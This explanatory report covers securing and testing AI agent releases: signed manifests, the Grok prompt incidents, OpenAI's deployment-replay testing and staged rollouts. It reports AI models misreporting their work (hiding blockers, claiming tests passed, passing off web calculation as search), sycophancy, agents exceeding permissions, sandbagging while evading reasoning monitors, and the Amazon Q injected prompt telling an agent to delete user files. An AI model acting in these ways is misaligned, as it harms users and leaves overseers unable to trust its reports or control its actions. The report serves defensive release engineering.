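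Each tool needs two hashes, one for its definition and one for its code, because the two can change separately. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) lists three ways the operator of a tool server can abuse an earlier approval: changing the tool after the user has accepted it, returning to an old version with a known flaw, or expanding the tool's powers in steps that each look minor. To catch gradual expansion, approvers have to compare a new version with the one they originally accepted as well as with the last one. Other researchers have proposed signed tool manifests, which would expose a changed definition. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that widely used agent frameworks can let an updated tool keep the permissions that users granted to its earlier version. The company can avoid this by tying each permission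 to the hash of the tool's code, so that the permission lapses when the code changes.

The list of permitted combinations is needed because the fleet is never all on one version. While release 58 goes out, the company has two models, two prompts and three harness versions in use, or 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible combinations. It has tested four: the old model with prompt 40 on each of the three harness versions, and the new model with prompt 41 on harness 7.3. The harness blocks the other eight. A machine running harness 7.1 stays on the old model and prompt until it restarts. If the agent can switch to a backup model partway through a session, as Claude Code does when a safety filter flags a request, the list needs a separate tested entry for the backup model with its own prompt.

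The company must also decide what happens when the manifest expires. A car with expired metadata should still start, because a stranded driver is in danger. A coding agent can more safely refuse to begin new work, but then 100,000 developers would lose their tool at once if the approvers forgot to renew the manifest. A reasonable compromise is to warn administrators a week ahead and, after the expiry date, to let agents read files and suggest changes but not edit files or run commands.

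### Who approves a release and who hands it out

Uptane's split between offline approval and an online director also suits agents. The company's release approvers sign the manifest with keys they keep on hardware devices away from the update servers. An automatic rollout service then signs an instruction for each agent, perhaps assigning release 58 to 1,000 agents today and leaving 99,000 on release 57. Every harness needs both signatures before it changes anything.

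An attacker who took over the rollout service could move agents among approved releases or hold them on an old one, but could not write a new system prompt for them or pair the new model with the old prompt. This is stricter than Uptane's default, in which only the online director checks whether the parts of an update are compatible. Moving the compatibility list into the offline manifest is worth the extra work for agents because mismatched models and prompts are likely to cause trouble routinely, even without an attacker.

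The remaining roles also have counterparts. A few senior people hold the root keys offline and use them to replace approvers who leave or lose their keys. The harness uses an online timestamp to identify the newest manifest. Delegation lets a toolmaker sign its own tools and the model's provider sign its statement about the weights, but neither can add anything to a release without the approvers. Each harness sends a signed report of its version, settings and assembled prompt hash, much as a car reports the software on its ECUs. The rollout service compares these reports with the manifest and flags any agent that does not match.

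Two-person approval works only if neither signer wrote the change. The company might require one signature from the team responsible for the agent's behavior and one from the security team. Both signers should see the complete prompt with the changes marked, because a reviewer who sees only the edited line may miss a conflict with an instruction elsewhere.

A bot like Grok has no harness on the user's machine, so the server that assembles the prompt has to check it. The server should refuse to call the model unless the prompt text matches a manifest with enough signatures. People who can edit prompts must not be able to edit or disable that check.

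The main objection to two-person signing is that it could delay a prompt correction that a company wants to make within minutes. When xAI fixed Grok 4 in July 2025, it added an instruction telling the model not to search the web for information about itself, and later appended three more words to that instruction. Each edit would have needed two signatures. To avoid delays, a company can keep an approver on call at all hours. It can also let one engineer on duty pause the agent or select a release that the approvers have already signed, since neither action gives the model new text.

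### Which of the Grok failures two signatures would have stopped

Requiring a second signature would probably have stopped the February change. The employee hadn't asked anyone, and xAI's leadership rejected the change as soon as they learned of it. Under a signing rule, the employee would have had to show the line to a colleague first, though the colleague might also have thought it would help and approved it.

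Whether a check would have prevented the May change depends on where the check runs. xAI already required review, but someone got around it. A review rule in a code repository applies only to changes made through that repository. If the live server had required two signatures, someone with access to the prompt but only one key could not have made the change. Someone who could also replace the server's software could have removed the check, and xAI disclosed too little to rule that out.

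Two signatures on the July 7 code update would probably not have kept the harmful instructions from reaching the model. The instructions were old text that a change to upstream code brought back into use. The signers would have reviewed only the code change, and could have given valid signatures in good faith. Checking a hash of the assembled prompt would have blocked the release, because the prompt no longer matched the text in the manifest. The signers would then have had to read the extra lines, but they might still have approved them. An instruction to be engaging looks harmless, and xAI's own engineers needed experiments to find out which lines were to blame.

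Signing would not have stopped the line that xAI added over the July 4 weekend either, because xAI published it openly and apparently wanted it there.

### Why the model and the prompt need one version number

The same system prompt can work well with one model and badly with another. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles blocking their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". Such omissions matter a great deal in a coding agent, which might fail to find the real customer data, test its code on made-up data, and report that everything passed.

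OpenAI added instructions to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent, and reports that they substantially reduce the omissions. The behavior a Codex user sees therefore depends on both GPT-6.2 and those instructions. An operator who calls the same model from a different harness has to write and test its own version of them. If the example company were using GPT-6.2 and restored an older prompt to fix an unrelated complaint, the omissions could return even though the model hadn't changed. If it went back to the older model and kept the new instructions, it would be running a combination that perhaps nobody had tested.

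Grok 4 needed the same kind of repair. When asked for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject, so xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis. An instruction like this compensates for one model's behavior, and there is no reason to expect it to suit the next model. Approvers who see it without the model's version number can't tell whether it is still needed.

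An article in Tech Policy Press reports research finding that system prompts give only weak guarantees of behavior. The effect of an instruction can depend on its phrasing and formatting, the length of the context and the other safeguards in place, and it may differ even between models of the same family. For example, Anthropic's limit on message length in Claude Code made two models perform worse. Before xAI explained the July incident, Willison guessed that a change to the system prompt had caused it. The programmer Ian Bicking called this credulous, arguing that a small prompt change would not push other companies' models into Nazism. The experiments that xAI described do suggest that the old prompt lines set off the behavior. Bicking may also be right that a better-trained model would have resisted them, in which case the prompt and the model's training together caused the behavior.

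Approvers must sign the same version that the testers ran. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that when GPT-6.2 came out, early testers complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing answers. OpenAI believes that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those testers and the public were using different models under the same name. Including the manifest's hash in the test report avoids this confusion, because any late change to the model, prompt or settings changes the hash.

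### What the user of a hosted model can check

A car can hash new software before installing it. The harness can likewise hash its own code, the prompt it assembles and the tools on the developer's machine, but it can't hash the hosted model because it receives only the model's output. The reply usually includes a model name, but the server could put any name there. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, and this may well be true, but customers can't check it from their own machines.

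Uptane also assumes that the carmaker is honest. A user who wonders whether Grok's published prompt is the real one doubts the publisher itself, which holds all the signing keys. Model signing, public release logs and hardware attestation each address part of this problem.

**Model signing** lets people who download a model detect changes to its files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes. If someone later replaces a file of weights, or the file that controls how the model splits text into pieces, the new file's hash won't match the one in the signed list.

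Publishers can sign with an ordinary private key or through Sigstore, a free service designed to spare them from guarding a key for years. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that ties the account to a temporary key for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the list, records the signature in a public log and discards the key. A user can check that the signature is valid and was logged while the certificate was in force. A successful check proves that the holder of a particular account signed exactly these files, but not which files a remote server has loaded.

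Model signing is therefore most useful to a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. If the example company did this, it could check the weights hash in its manifest every time a server started. It would also become responsible for running the servers and verifying the "provider" entries in the table. A provider of hosted models can use the same check internally to detect tampering between the training cluster and the machines that serve customers.

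**Public release logs** make it hard to show different releases to different people. The provider adds every manifest to a log that allows additions but no edits or deletions. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash summarizes the whole log. To prove a manifest is included, the log's operator supplies one neighboring hash for each level, and the user recomputes the summary. The proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a log of a million manifests needs only about 20 hashes. Independent monitors compare the summaries they receive, which exposes an operator who deletes an entry or keeps two versions of the history.

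A log would have improved on xAI's GitHub page if users' software had refused any release missing from the log, because xAI could not then have forgotten to publish one. But someone still has to read the entries, and users of a hosted bot have no software that can refuse a release. The log proves only that the company committed to a manifest at a certain time, and its servers could be running something else.

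A company can log a prompt without revealing it by logging a hash of the prompt combined with a long random number. After an incident, it can disclose the prompt and the number to an auditor or a court, which can then confirm that the text matches what the company logged on that date. Without the random number, an outsider could guess likely changes to a known prompt and hash each guess until one matched. This would not satisfy the AI Futures Project, which wants the public to read the prompts, but it would stop a company from later passing off a different prompt as the one it logged.

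**Hardware attestation** is meant to show what software a server is running. A special processor hashes the software as the server loads it, then signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the hash in a public log. If both checks succeed, the device sends the request, encrypted so that only the attested machine can read it. Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Private Cloud Compute is the closest existing counterpart to a car's check on its own software.

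Attestation proves only what the processor measured. A server might attest to its operating system and its serving program, then load the system prompt from a database. An edit to that prompt, like the one of May 14, could leave the attestation valid. For attestation to cover a whole release, the measured program must reject any weights, prompt or settings that don't match the signed manifest, and outsiders must be able to inspect that program.

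The user also has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on the memory of protected Intel and AMD servers. They extracted secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys, which an attacker could use to fake the evidence. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is difficult for a distant criminal to get, but a provider has it for every server in its own data center. Attestation therefore gives users less assurance against a dishonest provider than against a careless one or an outside intruder.

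### A malicious prompt in an official release

A release can pass all of these checks and still be harmful. In July 2025, an attacker inserted a malicious prompt into Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. The attacker used an over-privileged access token to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon built version 1.84.0 from that repository and released it on July 17 through the official marketplace, where the extension had nearly a million installations.

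The added prompt instructed an AI agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" by deleting the user's files and then their cloud resources. Amazon learned of the problem from security researchers on July 23, withdrew the version and released a clean one. Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running and that no customer's systems changed.

Amazon did not know what it was publishing, and a developer who checked the extension would have found nothing wrong. The signature correctly showed that the extension came from Amazon's account, its files matched the ones Amazon had published, and it was the newest version, so it would also have passed a rollback check.

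Two approvers could have caught the instruction to wipe a computer by checking a list of every change since the previous release, because such an instruction is hard to overlook in plain English. They would have missed it if they had signed whatever the build system produced. A behavioral test might also have missed it, because the code failed to run and the extension would probably have behaved normally.

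## Testing the new version before release

The company has to run a release to learn how it behaves, because signatures and hashes can show only that every agent received exactly the release its approvers signed. OpenAI tested its April 2025 GPT-4o update in several ways and got good results from most of them, but it began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

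GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI usually tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

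One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

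Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of problems in areas such as math, coding and conversation, without involving users. The results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, these users seemed to like it. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so a good score on that measure was weak evidence that the answers had improved.

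Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model before launch, thought the model "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

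The company therefore had to decide whether to act on good numbers or on a vague complaint from experienced people. It launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday they had seen that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, they began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

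OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough proxy or a tester's opinion. Previously, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The company also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks and planned to let volunteers try some releases early in an opt-in "alpha" phase. In the system card for GPT-5, a later model, OpenAI listed less sycophancy among the main advances.

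A sycophancy test should catch the next sycophantic model, but it would do little to catch problems nobody has identified yet. OpenAI's promise to act on testers' opinions may therefore matter more than the new test.

### Five tests for release 58

Suppose the example company is testing release 58, which moves the fleet to a new model and adds six lines to the system prompt. It starts with automatic tests, because they take little effort to run and can rule out a bad version before anyone works with it for a day. Every test uses the full combination in the manifest. The changes in the GPT-4o update looked good individually, so testing the new model and the new prompt lines separately isn't enough.

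A regression set is a fixed collection of tasks that the company runs on both the old and the new version. Software can check each result. In a typical task, the agent must fix a bug in a small project so that the project's own tests pass. After every incident, the company adds a task that would have exposed the problem. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI similarly checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. Jailbreaks are requests written to get around a model's safety training.

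Behavior tests come next, and they measure how the agent did the work. An agent might fix a bug but delete an unrelated folder, or report that the code passed tests it never ran. Failing some of these behavior tests should block the release, and the company should set the pass marks before it sees any results, because a team with a launch date can easily find reasons to excuse a near miss. By September 2026, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block a model's release even to OpenAI's own staff. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include one on deception in coding and one on how the model behaves when its search tool is broken.

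The company then tests the prompt by removing the new lines one at a time. xAI used this method, called ablation, only after Grok's July 2025 incident, but it works just as well before a release. If there are six new lines, the company tests the full prompt and six versions that each lack one line. If the score goes up when a line is missing, that line is probably harmful. When either of two lines is enough to cause a problem, removing only one won't reveal it, because the other is still there. To catch such cases, the company can also remove every pair of lines, which adds 15 versions.

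When the model changes, the old prompt lines need ablation too, since some may correct habits that the new model doesn't have. But ablation reveals only the effects that the tests measure. The line about message length that hurt Claude Code's coding had passed weeks of tests.

After the automatic tests, people use the agent for real work. OpenAI calls its version of this "vibe checks" and assigns it to experienced model designers who know its written principles well. Testers can notice changes that nobody thought to measure, such as a new reluctance to admit doubt. Their reports are often vague, which makes them hard to weigh. The company can make them more useful by asking each tester to write down any concerns, with examples, before seeing the test scores. Someone can then turn the examples into a quick test. If OpenAI's testers had collected a few dozen answers that felt off, a colleague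 might have spotted what they had in common.

Finally, the company has the new version replay real tasks from the fleet. This test is the most expensive of the five and the closest to actual use.

### Tasks that the old version got right

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. An average score can hide negative flips because the new version may fix more cases than it breaks. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason not to judge an update by its overall score. Suppose the old version passes 850 of 1,000 tasks, and the company has two candidates for release 58.

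| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that only the new version passes | 40 | 110 |
| Tasks that only the old version passes (negative flips) | 10 | 60 |
| Total passed, out of 1,000 | 880 | 900 |

Candidate B has the better average but six times as many negative flips. Whether it is the better release depends on which 60 tasks it breaks. Few developers will notice if those tasks are scattered, but if 50 of them involve changing a database's structure, the agent will suddenly become unreliable for developers who do that work every day. Those developers will also be slow to notice, because they have learned to trust the agent with those tasks.

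Muse and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the tests into slices, which are groups of related tasks, and failing the update if even one slice falls below its threshold. Because good slices are hard to choose by hand, their software forms them from similar tasks on which the old version either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. It then runs a few tasks from each slice on the new version and studies the logs. For example, it measures how the agent moves between stages such as exploring the code, editing it and testing the result. An agent that keeps jumping back and forth may be struggling with the task. The software uses such signs to predict which slices the new version is most likely to do worse on, so that a company with little money for tests can run those first. This method found the slices with worse results sooner than a random order did, but the researchers tried it only on agents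 that fix reported software bugs.

Negative flips also occur by chance, because an agent can act differently on the same task even when its version hasn't changed. If it has a 90% chance of passing each task, then in two runs of the same version it will pass the first time and fail the second on about 9% of tasks (0.9 × 0.1). That is about 90 apparent negative flips in 1,000 tasks. Candidate B's 60 would not be evidence that the update caused failures if they came from one run of each version. The company has to run each task several times, and should also compare the old version with itself to see how many flips occur by chance.

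### How many runs a comparison needs

Random variation also affects pass rates. If the old version passes 90 runs of 100 and the new one passes 86, the new one may be worse or may have been unlucky. The number of runs needed to tell depends on how small a fall the company wants to detect and how often it is willing to be wrong. Bhardwaj gives this formula for the number of runs of each version:

n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

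Here p is the old version's pass rate and q is the lower rate the company wants to be able to detect. The value of a sets the risk of a false alarm, and is 1.645 for a 5% chance of flagging a harmless update. The value of b sets the power, which is the chance of catching a real fall, and is 1.282 for 90% power.

The value of (1.645 + 1.282)² is about 8.56. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the square of the difference is 0.01, so the test needs about 214 runs per version. A fall from 90% to 87% needs about 1,930. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so a fall about a third as large needs about nine times as many runs.

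These numbers are valid only if each run is independent evidence about what is being measured. Running one task 214 times gives a good estimate for that task but very little information about others. To learn how the agent does on database work in general, a company needs to test it on many different database tasks.

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. Running both versions 214 times on each of 50 types of task would take 21,400 runs and cost the company $107,000 to $321,000. Simple tasks are far cheaper. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 test runs cost $227 in total, about three cents each. The company can save money by reusing the old version's results from the last release if nothing in that version or its surroundings has changed.

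A sequential test can save more runs by keeping a running score and stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. Suppose the agent should pass 90% of runs and the company wants to catch a fall to 80%. In Bhardwaj's version, a failure moves the score about six times as far as a pass, because failures should be rare. Twenty passes in a row are enough to accept the agent, and five failures in a row to reject it. Sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. The company has to fix the stopping limits in advance. If it keeps checking an ordinary test until the result looks bad, it will get more false alarms than it planned for, a problem that also arises during a staged rollout.

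Running many tests at once also creates false alarms. With 50 separate tests and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, a harmless update has a 92% chance of failing at least one. Bhardwaj corrects for this by counting the worst of the 50 results as a failure only if chance would produce a result that bad less than 0.1% of the time, with slightly looser limits for the next ones. At the 0.1% limit, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 478 runs per version instead of 214.

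### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Most software tests either pass or fail. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, inconclusive, for results that do not justify either answer.

Suppose the company requires an agent to succeed at least 85% of the time. It computes a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true success rate in about 95% of such experiments. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above 85% and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its success rate is 90%, but the range is about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 90 successes in 100 runs. After 180 successes in 200 runs, the bottom of the range is just above 85% and the agent passes.

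When comparing two versions, the company also picks the smallest fall it cares about. The update fails if the measured fall is at least that large and unlikely to be due to chance. It passes if the test found no convincing fall and had enough runs to catch one that mattered. If the test found no convincing fall but had too few runs, the result is inconclusive.

Twenty runs without a convincing difference are very weak evidence against a fall from 90% to 87%, yet teams often treat "we found no problem" as a pass. The company should record the verdict as inconclusive, whether it then does more runs or accepts the uncertainty and releases the update to a very small group first. It should do the same when no test exists for a behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so more runs of its existing tests would not have produced a result for it.

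### Replaying real traffic

People who write tests can only cover the situations they think of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that avoids this limit by using conversations people have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the full account in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated auditor searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior the researchers weren't tracking, and they add any important ones to their list. They then write fixed instructions for a grading model and count how often each kind occurs. They use these counts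 to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release, then check the predictions by grading real conversations the same way.

The sample contained about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, the API and conversations with attached files.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior before they looked at the measurements from real traffic. But the replay software included an improvement made after GPT-5.4's release, so OpenAI could not have used these exact predictions to decide whether to launch. The researchers made their predictions for earlier models retrospectively.

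#### How accurate the predictions were

Across the models, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If a problem occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical prediction would have been 15 or about 7. When the rate of a problem rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's existing test, which uses a collection of difficult prompts, did so in seven.

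Replay was about as accurate overall as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. Its predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage. This is because many rates barely changed. Of the 11 rates that changed substantially, replay was closer for eight. That advantage matters because companies test updates mainly to find out what has changed, but 11 cases from one release are not many.

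The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A realistic replay would have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates often differed, which suggested that the replay software didn't match the real product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause.

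Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can reveal unfamiliar problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their auditor would have caught it before release. But it was fairly common, and it was the only new problem they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

#### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 many conversations and asked it which were tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests. It labeled between 98.9% and 100% of standard tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

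A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also read the model's written reasoning. In a set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in 26.8% of cases that it was probably being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays. A model that behaves well in the scheming tests may therefore do so partly because it recognizes them, and replay largely avoids this problem.

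#### Replaying the work of agents

A coding agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. Running an untested agent on the real systems would risk the damage that the test is supposed to prevent.

OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent asks to read a file or run a command, the second model writes a plausible result. To do this, it can use a record of what happened in the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. If a command needs nothing outside the copied code, the second model can run it there.

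The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They asked another model, the judge, to pick the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated record. Without the extra help, the judge chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator were both built on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might tell the records apart more often. Replaying GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 gave rates of misbehavior close to the real ones. The replays also suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

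OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the new model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The example company could do the same with its fleet's tasks if its customers agree. It would have to build the simulated tools and keep copies of customers' code, which many customers may not allow. This kind of testing is even harder for people outside the company. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced OpenAI's private conversations with about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were useful for ordinary chat. For six kinds of agent-related misbehavior, such as lying about tools or claiming unfinished work was done, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Short public chats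 contain very little of the long, tool-heavy work in which these problems occur.

#### Rare failures and new situations

Replay works for problems that are common enough to turn up in the sample. The fault in the example fleet spoils one task in 10,000, so the company would have to replay about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and the grader would also have to notice it. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million tasks would probably not appear in a million replays, but the fleet does 2 million tasks a day and would run into it about every five days.

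To look for rare and serious failures, the company needs people who deliberately try to provoke them. OpenAI recommends using replay alongside such tests. Williams and colleagues also suggest sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting the totals to account for this, but they have not yet done so.

Old conversations are also a poor guide to new uses. If release 58 is the first release that can manage a company's cloud servers, developers will ask it to do so, but the old logs contain no such requests. OpenAI replays only one reply in each chat, so it wouldn't see how the user reacts or how the conversation continues. This matters for sycophancy, which can do harm over many exchanges.

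Replay might still have helped in April 2025. It would have produced thousands of flattering answers to real questions before anyone outside OpenAI saw them, but a person or a grader would still have needed to recognize the flattery as a problem. The 19 kinds of misbehavior that Sheahan and Carroll tracked include emotional reliance but not sycophancy as a separate category.

### Test scores that were also rewards

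A metric can improve while the behavior it measures becomes harder to see. Suppose a company wants its model to take fewer shortcuts, such as rewriting a failing test instead of fixing the bug. During training, the company penalizes the model whenever it mentions a shortcut in its written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

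Anyone who then counted shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would find fewer either way and could report an improvement that had not happened.

The GPT-4o update went wrong in a similar way, because OpenAI trained the model on users' approval and then relied on users' approval to test it. A company should therefore keep some tests out of training entirely and check before each release whether any score it relies on was also used as a reward.

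Graders that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable even without such a penalty. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitor detecting it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol.

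A good alternative to reading a coding agent's reasoning is to compare what the agent told the user with what it did. The harness can record every file the agent changed and every command it ran, so the company can check, for example, whether the agent ran the tests it said it ran.

### When the numbers and the testers disagree

In September 2026, OpenAI again had a new model that was better in some ways and worse in others, but this time it held the model back. GPT-6.1 Astra was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest about what it had and had not done. She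 also said it was more inclined to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The improvement and the second fault are closely related. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that Jain said the model had become more persistent. Persistence helps an agent finish a hard task, but also makes it more likely to work around an obstacle that was there for a reason. A single average of all the tests could still have shown GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement.

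This decision was easier than the one in 2025 in some ways. The alignment tests showed the problem, so nobody had to overrule good results because of a feeling. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be careful. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorization. The announcement came a day before a White House meeting with AI executives. The case shows that a company can stop a release that is weeks away, but not what it would do under less pressure and with a rival about to launch.

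It also leaves open how much worse a model has to be before its release is blocked. Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI published the system card for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released that model even though it more often failed to mention obstacles, and relied on the extra instructions in Codex to reduce the problem. This may well have been reasonable, but a rule against releasing any model that is less honest would have stopped both models, so OpenAI must have weighed the size of the problem and the chances of fixing it.

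In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product to the public. The company that decides also bears the cost of waiting. Handing the decision to someone else is difficult because only the developer has access to the best evidence, replays of recent private conversations. An outside body would need access to those replays or would have to rely on the developer's summary of them.

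The example company has a smaller version of the same conflict, because the people who built release 58 want to ship it. It can settle in advance who decides. If the release fails a blocking test, only someone outside the team that built it can grant an exception, and they must do so in writing. If a hands-on tester objects, the release waits for a fixed time, perhaps three days, while colleagues try to turn the objection into a test. If they succeed, that test determines whether the release ships. If they can't, the person responsible for the agent's behavior decides and signs a short explanation that goes into the record with the manifest.

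Testers with this power will often be wrong, and a three-day wait can do harm when the update fixes a security flaw. If the fix is urgent, the company can ship it alone on the old model and prompt and delay the rest of the release. For an ordinary update, a three-day wait does little harm. OpenAI took about five days to roll out its update, monitor it over a weekend and reverse it, and the public was using the model for most of that time.

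## Releasing the update in stages

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks, and the computers began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. This protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were not back online until July 29.

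According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released its program code in stages. Each new version went to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July file skipped these stages because it contained settings for spotting new kinds of attack, which the company classed as "not code or a kernel driver".

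The file had passed an automatic check, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the check missed the fault. The settings had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. In four earlier releases, the 21st field had held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the July settings required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

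Four successful releases were therefore weak evidence that the next would be safe. The crashes came so quickly that releasing the update to even a few hundred machines first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

In a staged rollout, the canary is the first small group to receive the update, and the soak period is the minimum time the update runs at one stage before moving to the next.

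### Settings and prompts

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on December 5, 2025. Its engineers were gradually releasing a firewall change to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned the tool off through a settings system that reaches every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic it serves. By May 2026, Cloudflare had started releasing high-risk settings the way it releases software, gradually and with health checks and automatic rollback.

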